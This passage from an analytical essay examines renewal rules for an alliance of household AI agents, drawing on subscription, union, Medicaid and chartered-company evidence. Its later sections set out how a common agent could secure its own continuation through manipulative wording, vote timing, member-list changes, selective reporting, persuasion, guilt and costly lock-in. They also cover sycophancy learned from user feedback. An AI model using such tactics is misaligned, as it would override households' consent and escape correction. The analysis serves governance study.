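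The households can reduce the problem by arranging for the batteries to keep their value if the alliance lapses. The batteries could keep running under a simple maintenance contract, or the members could sell them and share the proceeds. The savings would then depend less on renewal. This is harder with a jointly trained agent or pooled records, which may be worth little once the alliance ends.

### Early votes, staggered dates and terms fixed in advance

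Voting early makes the problem of a bad last month arise sooner but does not solve it. In the four-month example, suppose the households vote after month two of each term on whether to renew at the end of month four. If they say yes, the delegates have four more months before the next vote, as before. If they say no, the delegates know the end date and, according to the theory, defect in months three and four, so two months of cooperation are lost. The required probability is still 27 per cent, but the critical month is now month two.

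An early vote still has practical advantages. The alliance can invest with confidence if the households renew it, and the households have time to find other suppliers if they don't. The experiments also suggest that some delegates would go on cooperating after a refusal. But the households have to judge the alliance on less experience.

Staggering the end dates keeps all members from having the same last day. If the two-year memberships of the 10,000 households ended evenly across 24 months, only about 417 delegates would be in their last month at any time. The economist Jacques Crémer showed in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations* (1986) that an organisation can keep its members cooperating even though each has a known last day, as long as they leave at different times. Members about to leave contribute little, but the others keep contributing because they expect to be allowed the same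 when they are about to leave.

Staggered memberships, like any individual renewal, have a drawback for the households because they give members no chance to end the alliance together. The alliance could stagger the renewal of its powers instead, with one collective vote on electricity this year and another on insurance the next. A delegate that cheated on electricity just before the vote on it would still have something to lose on insurance.

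Fixing the next period's terms in advance is the best way to deal with the race. If the two regions agree at the start that any renewal will keep the equal split, neither gains by raising what it could save alone from 200,000 to 400,000 euros, because it would still get 500,000 from the alliance. This agreement fails if one region could save 600,000 euros alone, because it would then refuse to renew on those terms. It also fails if a region can let the alliance lapse and set up a new one the next day with a better share for itself.

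Moorhouse suggests that AI systems could make such promises more credible by enforcing the terms even against the party that built them, though the other side may struggle to verify that they will. Fixed terms also remove the chance to revise the bargain, which was the main benefit of end dates in the treaty record. The regions could keep some of that flexibility by fixing only how they divide the savings and leaving prices, data sharing and the agent's powers open to change.

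## Does having to say yes again change what people choose?

Cooperation near the end of a term depends on how likely renewal is, which depends partly on whether people who do nothing stay or leave. If staying requires an action, some people who would have stayed out of habit will leave, and others who want to stay will forget to reply. Nobody has measured these effects in an alliance of AI agents. Most of the evidence comes from subscriptions, trade unions and public health insurance, and only the research on permission prompts is about AI agents.

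### When a bank replaces a card

Most subscriptions renew automatically, so it is hard to tell a satisfied subscriber from one who has forgotten about the charge. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) uses card replacements to tell them apart. When a bank replaces a card because it has expired or gone missing, the customer usually has to enter the new details or the subscription ends. Replacement has little to do with whether the customer still likes the service, so if cancellations jump when it happens, many people had probably been paying for something they no longer wanted.

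The economists followed about 635,000 subscriptions to ten large American services, paid for with cards that banks replaced 6, 12 or 18 months after sign-up. About 2 per cent of the original subscribers dropped out in an ordinary month, compared with about 8 per cent in each of the two months around a replacement. Spending on petrol and groceries from the same accounts recovered completely, so customers had not simply switched to another card.

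Einav and colleagues estimated how much sellers gained from this, using a model in which a subscriber is attentive in any given month with probability $\lambda$. An attentive subscriber keeps the service only if it is worth the price, and an inattentive one keeps it regardless. Estimates of $\lambda$ averaged 0.18 and ranged from 0.045 to 0.50. Compared with full attention, inattention raised revenue by an average of 87 per cent, with an increase of 14 per cent for one service and 230 per cent for another.

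They then calculated what would happen if subscribers had to make an active choice at regular intervals.

| How often subscribers must choose | Average revenue above the level with full attention |
|---|---|
| Never | 87% |
| Every 24 months | 80% |
| Every 12 months | 67% |
| Every 6 months | 49% |
| Every 3 months | 28% |
| Every month | 0% |

A choice every six months removes about 45 per cent of the excess, but one every two years, like the households' renewal vote, removes less than a tenth. By then, most subscribers who want to leave have noticed the charge and cancelled, after overpaying for some months. With $\lambda=0.18$, the chance that an unwilling subscriber is still paying after two years is under 1 per cent:

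$$(1-0.18)^{24}\approx 0.009$$

For the service with the least attentive subscribers, where $\lambda$ is 0.045, the same calculation gives 33 per cent. An alliance may be closer to this second case, because a subscriber sees a charge every month, while a household whose agents buy its electricity may see nothing that prompts it to reconsider.

The data also fit a different model, in which people pay attention but find any change a nuisance. They keep a subscription they don't want to avoid the trouble of cancelling, and when their card changes they may drop one they still like to avoid entering the new details, so some of the cancellations are mistaken lapses. Einav and colleagues think inattention matters more, though they call the evidence circumstantial. About a fifth of the accounts that stopped paying for two months or more returned within the period they observed, which suggests that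 at least some people had not meant to leave for good.

Inertia was also stronger among customers who had used their card for a cash advance, an expensive way to borrow that economists treat as a sign of low financial sophistication. If the same is true of the households, automatic renewal would do the most harm to those least able to judge the alliance.

### Some people see it coming

The card study starts with people who had already subscribed, so it misses anyone who stayed away because they knew they would forget to cancel. Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026), in *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, looked for these people in an experiment with 1.4 million readers of a European newspaper. When readers reached the paywall, the newspaper offered them a trial of two or four weeks, free or for 99 cents. For some readers the trial became a paid subscription unless they cancelled, and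 for others it ended unless they renewed.

Readers who saw the automatic renewal offer were 35 per cent less likely to take out any subscription during the trial period. In the first months afterwards, their subscription rates were 20 to 38 per cent higher than the other group's, mostly because of inertia. More than half of those whose subscriptions had renewed automatically did not visit the newspaper's site in the two weeks after the trial. A subscriber who wants to leave has an estimated 85 per cent chance of failing to cancel in any given month.

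The advantage then faded. Over the trial and the following 20 months, 23 per cent fewer readers ever subscribed with automatic renewal. Some readers who might have become loyal customers never came back, perhaps because the offer had made them distrust the newspaper. Revenue per reader remained slightly higher with automatic renewal, but by month 16 the difference was no longer statistically significant.

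Miller and colleagues estimate that about half of those who subscribed during the trial period were prone to inertia, and that more than four in five of these knew it. A household that knows it will never get round to leaving has good reason to prefer an arrangement that ends by itself, so an end date might help an alliance recruit. Similarly, states seem to agree more quickly on treaties that expire.

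The newspaper also made renewal very easy. It emailed a one-click link about five days before the trial ended, then sent several reminders, and anyone who tried to read a paid article saw the offer again. The researchers assume that readers who want the newspaper won't lose it by forgetting to renew, since they will come back to read it. Households don't come back to an alliance that works in the background, so they might discover that it has lapsed only when the next electricity bill arrives.

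### Iowa counts silence as a no

A subscriber who forgets to renew loses only their own subscription, but one worker's silence in a trade union can help end an arrangement for everybody. Silence could have the same effect in the households' alliance if it lapsed collectively. A 2017 Iowa law requires most public-sector unions to win a new vote in each bargaining unit, the group of employees a union negotiates for, before each contract expires, usually every two or three years. Under the Iowa Administrative Code's *Tallying and certification of results* (2023), a majority of all employees in the unit must vote for the union, so anyone who does not vote in effect votes no.

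LaborPress, a labour news outlet, reported that 436 of 468 units kept their union in the main round of October 2017. Of 33,252 eligible workers, 28,448 voted yes and 624 voted no. The other 4,180 cast no valid vote and made up 87 per cent of the "no" side.

In some of the 32 units that lost their union, most of the people who voted wanted to keep it. Teachers in the North Linn school district voted 23 to 11 in favour, but the union needed votes from 25 of the 49 people eligible. The state teachers' association lost four of its 220 units by a total of 15 votes, although yes votes outnumbered no votes in all four. At a county conservation board with four employees, two voted yes, one voted no and one ballot was void, so the union fell one vote short. According to LaborPress, workers in units that lost could not form another union for two years.

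Later rounds had similar results. *State workers' unions in Iowa overwhelmingly win recertification* (Business Record, 2018) reports that all 21 unions of state workers won in 2018. *17 Public Sector Bargaining Units Dissolved in Iowa's Recertification Election* (Stroka, 2021) reports that 17 units of county and city workers lost their unions in 2021 and more than 150 units kept theirs. All 78 teachers' units that voted that year kept their unions.

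The Iowa Employment Appeal Board's *Tally of Ballots* (2024) shows that a union can win nearly every vote cast and still come close to losing. A union of state social services workers needed yes votes from 1,013 of the 2,025 workers in its unit. It got 1,208, with 6 against, and 811 workers did not vote. If 196 of the supporters had not voted either, the state would have ended their union despite a vote of 1,012 to 6.

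Administrative errors decided some cases without any vote. In the autumn of 2024, eight units lost their union because it had not paid the election fee, and five kept theirs automatically because the employer had not uploaded a list of voters, according to the Iowa Employment Appeal Board's *2024 Fall Recertification Election Debrief* (2025). The fee is two dollars per voter, with a minimum of 20 dollars. According to the board's guide to the 2025 election, workers vote by phone or online, not by mail, and the board relies on employers to pass on the instructions, even though employers negotiate against the unions.

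Unions survived in Iowa mainly because they campaigned hard for votes. The teachers' association made an automated call to all 22,000 workers in its units, and members elsewhere phoned those who were about to vote. In Cedar Rapids it won by 1,179 to 16 with only about 900 members, so hundreds of nonmembers must have voted for it. The law made the union seek support from people it could have ignored before. An alliance's common agent would have the same motive to seek support, and far more ways to influence the vote.

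Turnout among the households will probably be lower than the 87 per cent Iowa saw in 2017. Public employees there stood to lose the contract that sets their pay, and they had colleagues and union staff to remind them to vote. The households hardly know one another and would lose only a discount.

### Florida's unions that never reached a vote

Florida's 2023 law works differently. It bans public employers from deducting union dues from wages, and a union must apply for a new election every year if fewer than 60 per cent of the workers it represents pay dues. To get the election, it must first collect signed cards from enough workers. WLRN's *More than 63,000 Florida workers have lost union representation* counted 54 unions that the state had ended under the law by late August 2024. *From "Right-to-Work" to "No-Right-to-Exist"* (2026), an essay in New Labor Forum that opposes the law, gives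 an estimate of 69,000 workers affected by May 2025.

Of the 235 education bargaining units tracked in the essay, 32 had lost their union by April 2025. Those 32 never collected the cards needed to hold an election, and no union that held one lost. All of the teachers' units kept their unions, though about two thirds were below the 60 per cent threshold. All of the units of part-time college lecturers lost theirs, as did 18 of the 24 units of university and college support staff.

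We can't tell how many of these were mistaken lapses, because nobody asked the workers. Some may have cared little about their union. But part-time lecturers change jobs often and may have little contact with one another, so they could lose a union that most of them want. The alliance's households would be at least as scattered, and they too might depend on someone else to start the renewal.

Until 2026, a Florida union that reached an election needed only a majority of those who voted. Rohrer (2026) reports in *DeSantis signs bill hiking threshold for union votes, angering teachers' groups* that supporters of a stricter rule pointed to one university where three votes were enough to renew the graduate assistants' union. The new law, which took effect on 1 July 2026, requires at least half of the unit to vote and at least half of those voting to approve, according to the Florida Senate's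 *2026 Summary of Legislation Passed* (2026). In a unit of 1,000, a union with 490 votes in favor and none against would lose, but it would win if ten opponents also voted.

Supporters and opponents disagree about what these laws are for. In Iowa, Republicans said the law would hold unions accountable to all their members, while labour leaders said it was meant to reduce the number of unions, according to the Newton Daily News (2017). Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, said unions should not operate without the support of the people they claim to represent, and that the 2026 law would "provide once and for all for the decertification of partisan teacher unions". Democrats objected that the law exempts police and firefighters, whose unions often support Republicans.

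The exemption and the governor's second remark make it hard to believe that Florida only wanted to measure consent. But motives don't settle whether a renewal rule is a good one. The same rule can test support or wear an organisation down, depending on how much work it requires before anyone can vote. Florida's ban on payroll deductions made dues harder to pay just as a union's survival began to depend on how many people paid them.

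### Dropped for paperwork

Refusal and neglect are easier to tell apart when nearly everyone would want to say yes. Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes, costs most members little or nothing, and states normally check once a year whether each member still qualifies. During the pandemic, Congress paid states extra to keep everyone enrolled. States began removing people again in April 2023, and most had finished checking their members by mid-2024.

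According to the *Medicaid Enrollment and Unwinding Tracker* from KFF, a health policy research organisation, states had renewed coverage for more than 56 million people and dropped more than 25 million by September 2024. About 69 per cent of those dropped lost coverage for procedural reasons, such as a form sent to an old address or not returned in time. The state never established whether these people still qualified. The procedural share ranged from less than a third in some states to more than nine tenths in others, which suggests that much depended on how each state ran its renewals.

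Some people who lost Medicaid had found a job with insurance and ignored the renewal form, so not all of the losses were mistakes. The federal health department had forecast in 2022 that 15 million people would lose coverage, including 6.8 million who would still be eligible. In a KFF survey in early 2024, nearly half of the adults who had lost Medicaid had it back, and almost a quarter were uninsured.

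Computer systems caused further errors. In 2023 the federal government found that about 30 states were checking automatic renewals for whole families instead of for each person. A child could lose coverage because a parent had not returned a form, even though children qualify at higher family incomes. States had to restore coverage to about half a million people. An alliance that treats a household as one member could make a similar mistake if one adult's failure to reply ended everyone's membership.

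States avoided many Medicaid lapses by checking wages and other records they already held. About six in ten of the successful renewals needed no form. This works because Medicaid renewal depends on whether someone meets the conditions, which records can often show. An alliance can likewise use records to check that a household still lives in the region and pays its bills. But those records don't show whether the household consents, and assuming that it does would make renewal automatic again.

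### Asking again and again

If a single request can be missed, an alliance might ask more often, for instance whenever it adds a product or changes its common agent. AI agents already do something similar when they ask users for permission to run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of these requests. The high approval rate alone proves little, because most of the commands are harmless and should be approved.

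Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. The company hired 1,053 testers to do coding tasks with the agent, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of them refused it. The testers caught about 17 per cent of such commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most requests with an automated check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers also had no work of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual.

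Independent research shows the same habit in a milder form. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed software practitioners who use AI agents. Nearly half said they read permission requests carefully, a fifth said they approve by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. About three quarters said they look more closely when an agent asks to write or delete something or gain extra privileges. In a much smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 users said they click "Always Allow" to get rid of the prompts. An "Always Allow" button on a renewal notice would turn a sunset clause back into automatic renewal.

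However, people do not approve everything. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to decide on every action blocked about 60 per cent of the seven. Their approval varied by action, with 88 per cent allowing the agent to call the airport about a flight but only 21 per cent letting it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

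Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance for reading private data, spending, sending and deleting. For each kind of action, they could allow it, forbid it or have the agent ask. This group blocked only about 40 per cent of the seven actions. Four in five of their rules required the agent to ask, and when it did, they usually said yes. People may like to keep a decision open without being stricter when they make it.

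Yan's results and Anthropic's may differ because of the number of requests. Someone making eighteen decisions in one short session has time to think, while a programmer may face hundreds in a day. What a request covers probably matters too. Anthropic's users reject 39 per cent of its agent's plans but only 3 per cent of its individual permission requests. The comparison is imperfect because a plan is more likely than a routine command to need correction, but it gives some reason to ask the households one substantial question instead of many small ones.

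A vote every two years would not tire households by itself, but their agents may also belong to alliances for insurance, travel and childcare, each with its own renewals and changes to approve. The electricity vote would then arrive among many similar messages, and a household used to clearing those quickly would probably do the same with the vote.

### Which mistakes are worse?

When people don't respond to a renewal notice, automatic renewal keeps some who want to leave, while active renewal removes some who want to stay. Suppose that 8,000 of the 10,000 households want to stay in the alliance, 2,000 would rather leave, and 30 per cent of each group never respond to the notice. Under automatic renewal, 600 households stay by mistake. If memberships lapse without a response, those 600 leave as they wanted, but 2,400 others lose a membership they wanted to keep.

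Let $s$ be the share of households that want to stay, $C_R$ the harm of one mistaken renewal and $C_L$ the harm of one mistaken lapse. If both groups are equally likely to miss the notice, active renewal does less harm overall only when

$$(1-s)\,C_R > s\,C_L$$

If 80% of those who miss the notice would have renewed ($s=0.8$), lapsing by default does less harm than renewing by default only when a mistaken renewal is more than four times as harmful as a mistaken lapse. The share that misses the notice scales the harm under both rules by the same factor, so better reminders reduce the harm under either rule without changing which does less.

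For a buying group whose members can rejoin the next day, $C_L$ is small and the condition is easy to meet. In Medicaid, a lapse can leave someone without treatment, and most people want to stay, so relying on forms does a lot of harm.

The two groups may also miss the notice at different rates. Newspaper readers who used their subscription saw the renewal offer whenever they tried to read, so most of those who lapsed had lost interest. Active renewal leads to far fewer mistakes than the formula suggests when the people who value an arrangement are also the ones who notice the request. It leads to more when those people are hard to reach, as many Medicaid members were.

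When an alliance is renewed by collective vote, it can end because too many of its supporters forget to vote. If renewal needs 6,667 yes votes and 8,000 households, four fifths of the members, support it, at least 83 per cent of those supporters have to vote. The turnout in Iowa's 2017 elections would be just enough. With the 60 per cent turnout in the social services unit in 2024, only 4,800 supporters would vote, and the alliance would end.

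Active renewal still lets some households renew by mistake. Of the 2,000 households that would rather leave, 1,400 answer the notice. If half of those 1,400 click yes without reading it, 700 stay in an alliance they would reject if they thought about it, and the alliance can present each yes as a recent decision. Under automatic renewal these households would probably have stayed too, but nobody could have presented their silence that way.

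One advantage of mistaken lapses is that people tend to notice them. A patient finds out at the pharmacy, and a household finds out when its bill goes up. Medicaid gives many people 90 days to return a late form without applying again, and an alliance could allow a similar grace period. A household still in an alliance by mistake may never find out, because nothing draws its attention to the mistake.

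## How could an alliance manufacture its own renewal?

The common agent may write the renewal notice, keep the member list and report on its own results, so it can influence whether households click yes, click no or miss the notice. Nobody has tested whether an alliance of AI agents could use this influence to manufacture its own renewal, so the evidence comes from chartered companies, companion apps and experiments in which AI systems tried to change people's minds.

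In the earlier vote, 6,400 households voted yes and 3,000 did not answer, which left the renewal 267 votes short of two thirds. The common agent has to get that many more households to vote yes.

### The question, the date and the member list

An agent shared by a group of households could make its renewal more likely by how it words the question. "Keep your electricity discount?" would probably get more votes than "May the common agent go on using your data and signing contracts for you?", though both can describe the same renewal. The agent could also combine the renewal with something popular. If a single yes releases a refund and lets the agent choose everyone's insurer, households that only want the refund have to let the agent choose their insurer too.

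Timing gives the agent another advantage. It could send the notice in the week when the annual savings arrive, and avoid the week after a price rise. If the terms allow early votes and let the agent try again after a failure, it also gets several chances. Suppose each vote has a 30 per cent chance of passing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of three passes is

$$1-(1-0.3)^3\approx 0.66$$

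The agent may be able to win renewal by changing who counts as a member, without changing anyone's mind. If it removes 400 of the silent households from the list as inactive, the 6,400 yes votes become exactly two thirds of the remaining 9,600, and the renewal passes. It could instead recruit 800 new households with a welcome bonus. If they all vote yes, the alliance has 7,200 yes votes out of 10,800, again exactly two thirds. Both changes could have an innocent explanation, since some silent households will have moved away and most alliances want to grow.

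Shareholders of the East India Company used a similar trick in the 1760s. Anyone with at least 500 pounds of stock had one vote in company elections, so rival groups divided large holdings among their friends. Parliament responded in 1767 by requiring shareholders to hold their stock for six months before they could vote.

### A bank that asked four years early

The Second Bank of the United States timed its request for renewal carefully but failed to get it. The bank held the federal government's deposits, and its notes circulated as money. Its twenty-year charter from Congress ran until 1836, but at the end of 1831 the senators Henry Clay and Daniel Webster convinced its president, Nicholas Biddle, to ask for renewal early. According to the Miller Center's *Jackson opposes Second Bank of the United States*, the senators calculated that President Andrew Jackson would not dare to veto it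 just before the 1832 election. The Bill of Rights Institute recounts that Biddle had studied Congress and expected enough votes to pass a renewal but too few to override a veto.

The Bank could also lend money to the people who would decide on its renewal. In 1832, the majority of a House committee investigating the Bank reported that it had made easy loans to congressmen and newspapermen. According to VOA Learning English, the report also said that a New York newspaper that had opposed the Bank began to support it after secretly receiving money. But four of the committee's seven members opposed the Bank, and the three who favored it found all the charges false. Webster's interest is easier to establish, because he worked for the Bank as a lawyer and in December 1833 reminded Biddle to send his usual retainer.

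Jackson accused the Bank of increasing its loans from about 42 million to 70 million dollars in sixteen months to bring more people under its influence. The government's representatives on the Bank's board also reported to him on its printing expenses, in a document that DigitalNC reproduces. The Spectator, a British weekly, warned in October 1833 that this was party politics and that the charges weren't true merely because the president had made them. It added that Jackson owed his re-election partly to people who expected to benefit when he moved the government's deposits to state banks. An alliance's rivals could likewise try to make it lapse. For example, a supplier that wants the households as individual customers has a reason to make the alliance look worse than it is.

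Congress passed the renewal in the summer of 1832, but Jackson vetoed it, won reelection and began moving federal deposits out of the Bank the following year. Biddle then cut back lending, partly because the Bank had to shrink somewhat after losing deposits, but he also wrote privately that only evidence of suffering would have any effect on Congress. The credit squeeze hurt businesses and turned many people against the Bank, and its federal charter expired in 1836.

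The Bank's influence may have helped it in Congress, but that influence failed with President Jackson, who did not depend on the Bank's credit and could campaign against its power. A household alliance might have no one in Jackson's position. If every household gets its information, savings and voting reminders from the common agent, everyone who could stop a renewal depends on that agent.

### The agent's report on itself

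The common agent can mislead the households without telling them anything false. In the earlier example, where suppliers raised the price for non-members, the agent can truthfully report that members pay 120 euros a year less than non-members. It can leave out that members save only 20 euros compared with the price before the alliance existed, and that each would pay 60 euros to avoid sharing their data.

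A household can check its own bill but can't see the offers its agent turned down. Critics of the Second Bank complained of a similar problem. In December 1833, the Newbern Sentinel printed the charge that a committee chosen by the Bank's president made loans without most of the board knowing, and that no government director could sit on that committee. If the charge was true, the directors meant to watch the Bank for the public learned of some of its most important business only afterwards.

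### Persuasion just before the vote

Even if the reports are fair, the common agent can argue for renewal when the households decide, and AI systems are now very good at arguing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The AI systems shifted opinion by about 13 points more than a chat about something else did, while elite debaters, who had picked the topics and prepared for them, shifted it by about 8 points more.

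The fourth experiment is closer to a renewal vote because it measured what people did. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

The AI systems' advantage in the debates seems to come from how much information they can supply. They wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the human debaters, and their lead disappeared when the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants' suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were wrong.

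Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, the shift in opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An agent that wants votes therefore gains most by talking to people just before they decide. Many of the households may later return to their old opinion, but by then the alliance will have another two-year term.

Slow, hidden persuasion looks much weaker. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the chatbot began to argue against some users' views on a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted into the conversation. Eight weeks of this moved support for a payment of 1,500 dollars a month by about 1 percentage point, statistically indistinguishable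 from zero. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive scale of three questions, the hidden arguments had a small but detectable effect, about a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

If these effects carried over to a renewal vote, hidden persuasion would win about 100 votes among the 10,000 households, too few to close a gap of 267. An open conversation with every household would win about 2,100. These are only rough estimates, because opinions about a policy differ from votes on one's own electricity supply, and many households would never start the conversation.

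The hidden arguments had a weak effect partly because the chatbot rarely had an opening to make them. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten of the users it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention. A common agent would have more openings, because it could mention the alliance with every bill and offer. However, users whose habits gave the chatbot more than twice as many openings were no more persuaded than the others, so constant reminders might add little.

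Another test by Velez and colleagues may be a better guide to a renewal notice, which raises the subject without being asked. They paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot. For some users, the chatbot had instructions to present social media favourably. This favourable presentation moved opinion about half as much as the open conversation about basic income did, and more than half of the effect remained three weeks later.

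Persuasion can also provoke resistance. Users who received the hidden arguments were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would risk losing customers. An alliance would risk losing members only if they could easily leave.

An argument can be effective without being manipulative. If the common agent truthfully tells a silent household that the alliance saves it 60 euros a year and ends on Friday, the household may vote yes for a good reason. The people in these experiments might also have been right to change their minds. But none of the AI systems was arguing for its own continuation, as a common agent would be.

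### One more thing before you go

Companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners, try to keep users from leaving, at least for a few minutes. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play the user and send 200 goodbyes to each of six popular apps. Across five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of replies used emotional pressure, such as guilt or hints of something interesting to come. The rate for individual apps ranged from 13.5 to 59 per cent. The sixth app, a wellness app, never used such pressure.

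They then tested these manipulative replies on people who had just chatted with a companion for 15 minutes. People wrote an average of 0.23 more messages after a neutral goodbye and 3.6 more after the most effective tactic, in which the companion said it wanted to say one more thing. About three quarters of those who kept writing after a manipulative reply repeated that they wanted to leave. In a separate experiment, needy or controlling replies made readers more inclined to stop using an app, but the hint of one more thing did not.

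De Freitas and colleagues measured how long people stayed in a conversation, not whether they remained customers. Such delays would be enough to keep a household in an alliance only if renewal were automatic. Under a sunset clause, the agent needs the household to agree. A household that has started to refuse might still change its answer out of guilt after seeing a message that its neighbours will lose their discount.

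### Making a lapse expensive

The common agent can also act long before the vote to make refusal costly. Suppose it advances each household 200 euros for a new heating system, repayable at once if the alliance lapses. A household that would be 40 euros a year better off without the alliance would gain 80 euros over the next two-year term if it ended, but would have to repay 200 euros immediately. It might vote to renew even though it knows it would be better off without the alliance.

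The East India Company used loans in much the same way. A parliamentary inquiry in 1695 found that the Company had spent nearly 90,000 pounds in 1693, the year it got a new charter, mostly on favours for people in power. But in 1698 Parliament gave the trade to a rival company that lent the government 2 million pounds. The two companies merged about ten years later, and the united company lent another 1.2 million pounds without interest. Parliament could end the monopoly after 1726, but only with three years' notice and after repaying the loans. *Parting Companies*, a history of the English trading companies, treats the loans as a sign that the Company had accepted that the state's interests came before its own, but they also made the state less free to let the monopoly end.

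In 1730 a group of merchants offered the government a cheaper loan if it would open the trade to others. The Company kept its monopoly by paying 200,000 pounds and accepting less interest on what the government owed it. In 1744, when Britain was at war and the monopoly still had 22 years to run, the Company lent the government a further million pounds and won a 14-year extension. Like Biddle, the Company asked early, but the government needed its money.

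The loans delayed changes to the Company's terms but did not prevent them. Parliament opened most of the trade with India to competitors in 1813, ended the Company's commercial business in 1833 and took over its government of India in 1858. The people of India, whom the Company taxed and governed, had no say in any of the renewals.

A lapse can also harm people who have adapted to a particular system. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) argues that a new AI model is not a real replacement for an old one if people cannot carry over the ways of working they have built around it. A household that has spent two years teaching a merged agent its allergies, budgets and heating habits would lose that work if the records disappeared at the deadline. The lack of a way to export the records would be enough to pressure the household into renewing, even if the agent made no threats.

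### Attachment to an agent

Some households might vote yes because they have become fond of the common agent. Some ChatGPT users showed this kind of loyalty in August 2025, when OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model and removed most users' access to the older GPT-4o. They protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI brought the model back within days. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the first nine days. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o, often as a friend or companion, and 13 per cent described depending on it for practical work.

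*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. The protest fits this warning, but there is no evidence that GPT-4o encouraged it. Many users also had ordinary reasons to complain, such as losing without notice a tool they used for creative work. Wu, who studied 61,846 posts up to March 2026, found that people also questioned whether the replacement was adequate and whether OpenAI had managed the change reasonably.

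The posts are weak evidence of how common such attachment is, since those in Lai's study came from only 381 accounts. When OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT that February, it said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. This figure understates the model's following, because only paying customers could still choose it, but most users had clearly moved on. The same share of the 10,000 households would be ten, far too few to decide a vote. Those ten might still campaign much harder than everyone else, and OpenAI's first reversal came after complaints from what it called a subset of its paying users.

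Attachment could affect more votes if people were attached to their own household's delegate. They might not care about a common agent that negotiates with electricity suppliers, but they may talk every day to the delegate that plans their meals and helps their children with homework. If that delegate runs on the alliance's system and would lose its memory if the alliance lapsed, people voting on electricity contracts would in effect be deciding whether to keep their delegate.

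### Delegates that say yes for their households

The common agent could avoid having to persuade people if delegates vote on their households' behalf. Many of the 3,000 silent households might once have told their delegates to renew anything that saves money. If 267 of those delegates vote yes for that reason, the alliance continues. *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?* (Rida, 2025) gives renewing a subscription as an example of a routine task that an agent could do alone within limits its user has set. The delegates could treat the alliance as another subscription, although renewing it also renews the common agent's power to sign contracts.

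Rida explains that under European law, an agent's acceptance binds its principal only within the authority the principal gave it. The principal can generally reject a deal that exceeds this authority, unless the other side could reasonably believe the agent had it. A household that never allowed its delegate to renew the alliance might therefore be able to dispute the vote. But by the time it noticed, the common agent might have signed a two-year supply contract that relied on the result.

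*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) asks whether an agent must seek its user's consent periodically and, if so, how often. Kolt applies the law and economics of human agents, in which loyalty is a central problem, to AI agents. A delegate's loyalty would be especially doubtful in a renewal vote if the alliance supplied the delegate's information and paid its running costs. Kolt also warns that monitoring may not work well on agents that act very fast, at great scale and for reasons people cannot interpret.

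If all the delegates run on the same model, 10,000 votes may reflect little more independent judgement than one, because a slight tendency to favour renewal would appear in every delegate. If the delegates have merged into a single agent, that agent would be agreeing to its own continuation on everyone's behalf. Even a delegate that leaves the vote to its household can have much the same effect by recommending yes, because people readily approve what agents ask of them.

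### Renewal without a plan

All of this can happen even if the common agent has no desire to survive. If developers train it on whether households renew, training will strengthen whatever behaviour came before a renewal, including behaviour that nobody intended.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how training on users' approval helped make a model sycophantic. In April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Among other changes, the company had started using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check.

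User approval also misled OpenAI when it decided whether to release the update. People who tried the new version seemed to like it, while some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and released it, then began to withdraw it three days after completing the release. A renewal vote has a similar weakness, because it shows whether people approve of the agent but not whether it has served them well, and a mistaken renewal would last for two years.

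Training on approval can also teach a model to treat people differently. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. In the alliance, 2 per cent would be 200 households, three quarters of the votes that the common agent lacked. An auditor who read the agent's messages to 50 randomly chosen households would have about a 36 per cent chance of seeing none of the vulnerable ones:

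$$(1-0.02)^{50}\approx 0.36$$

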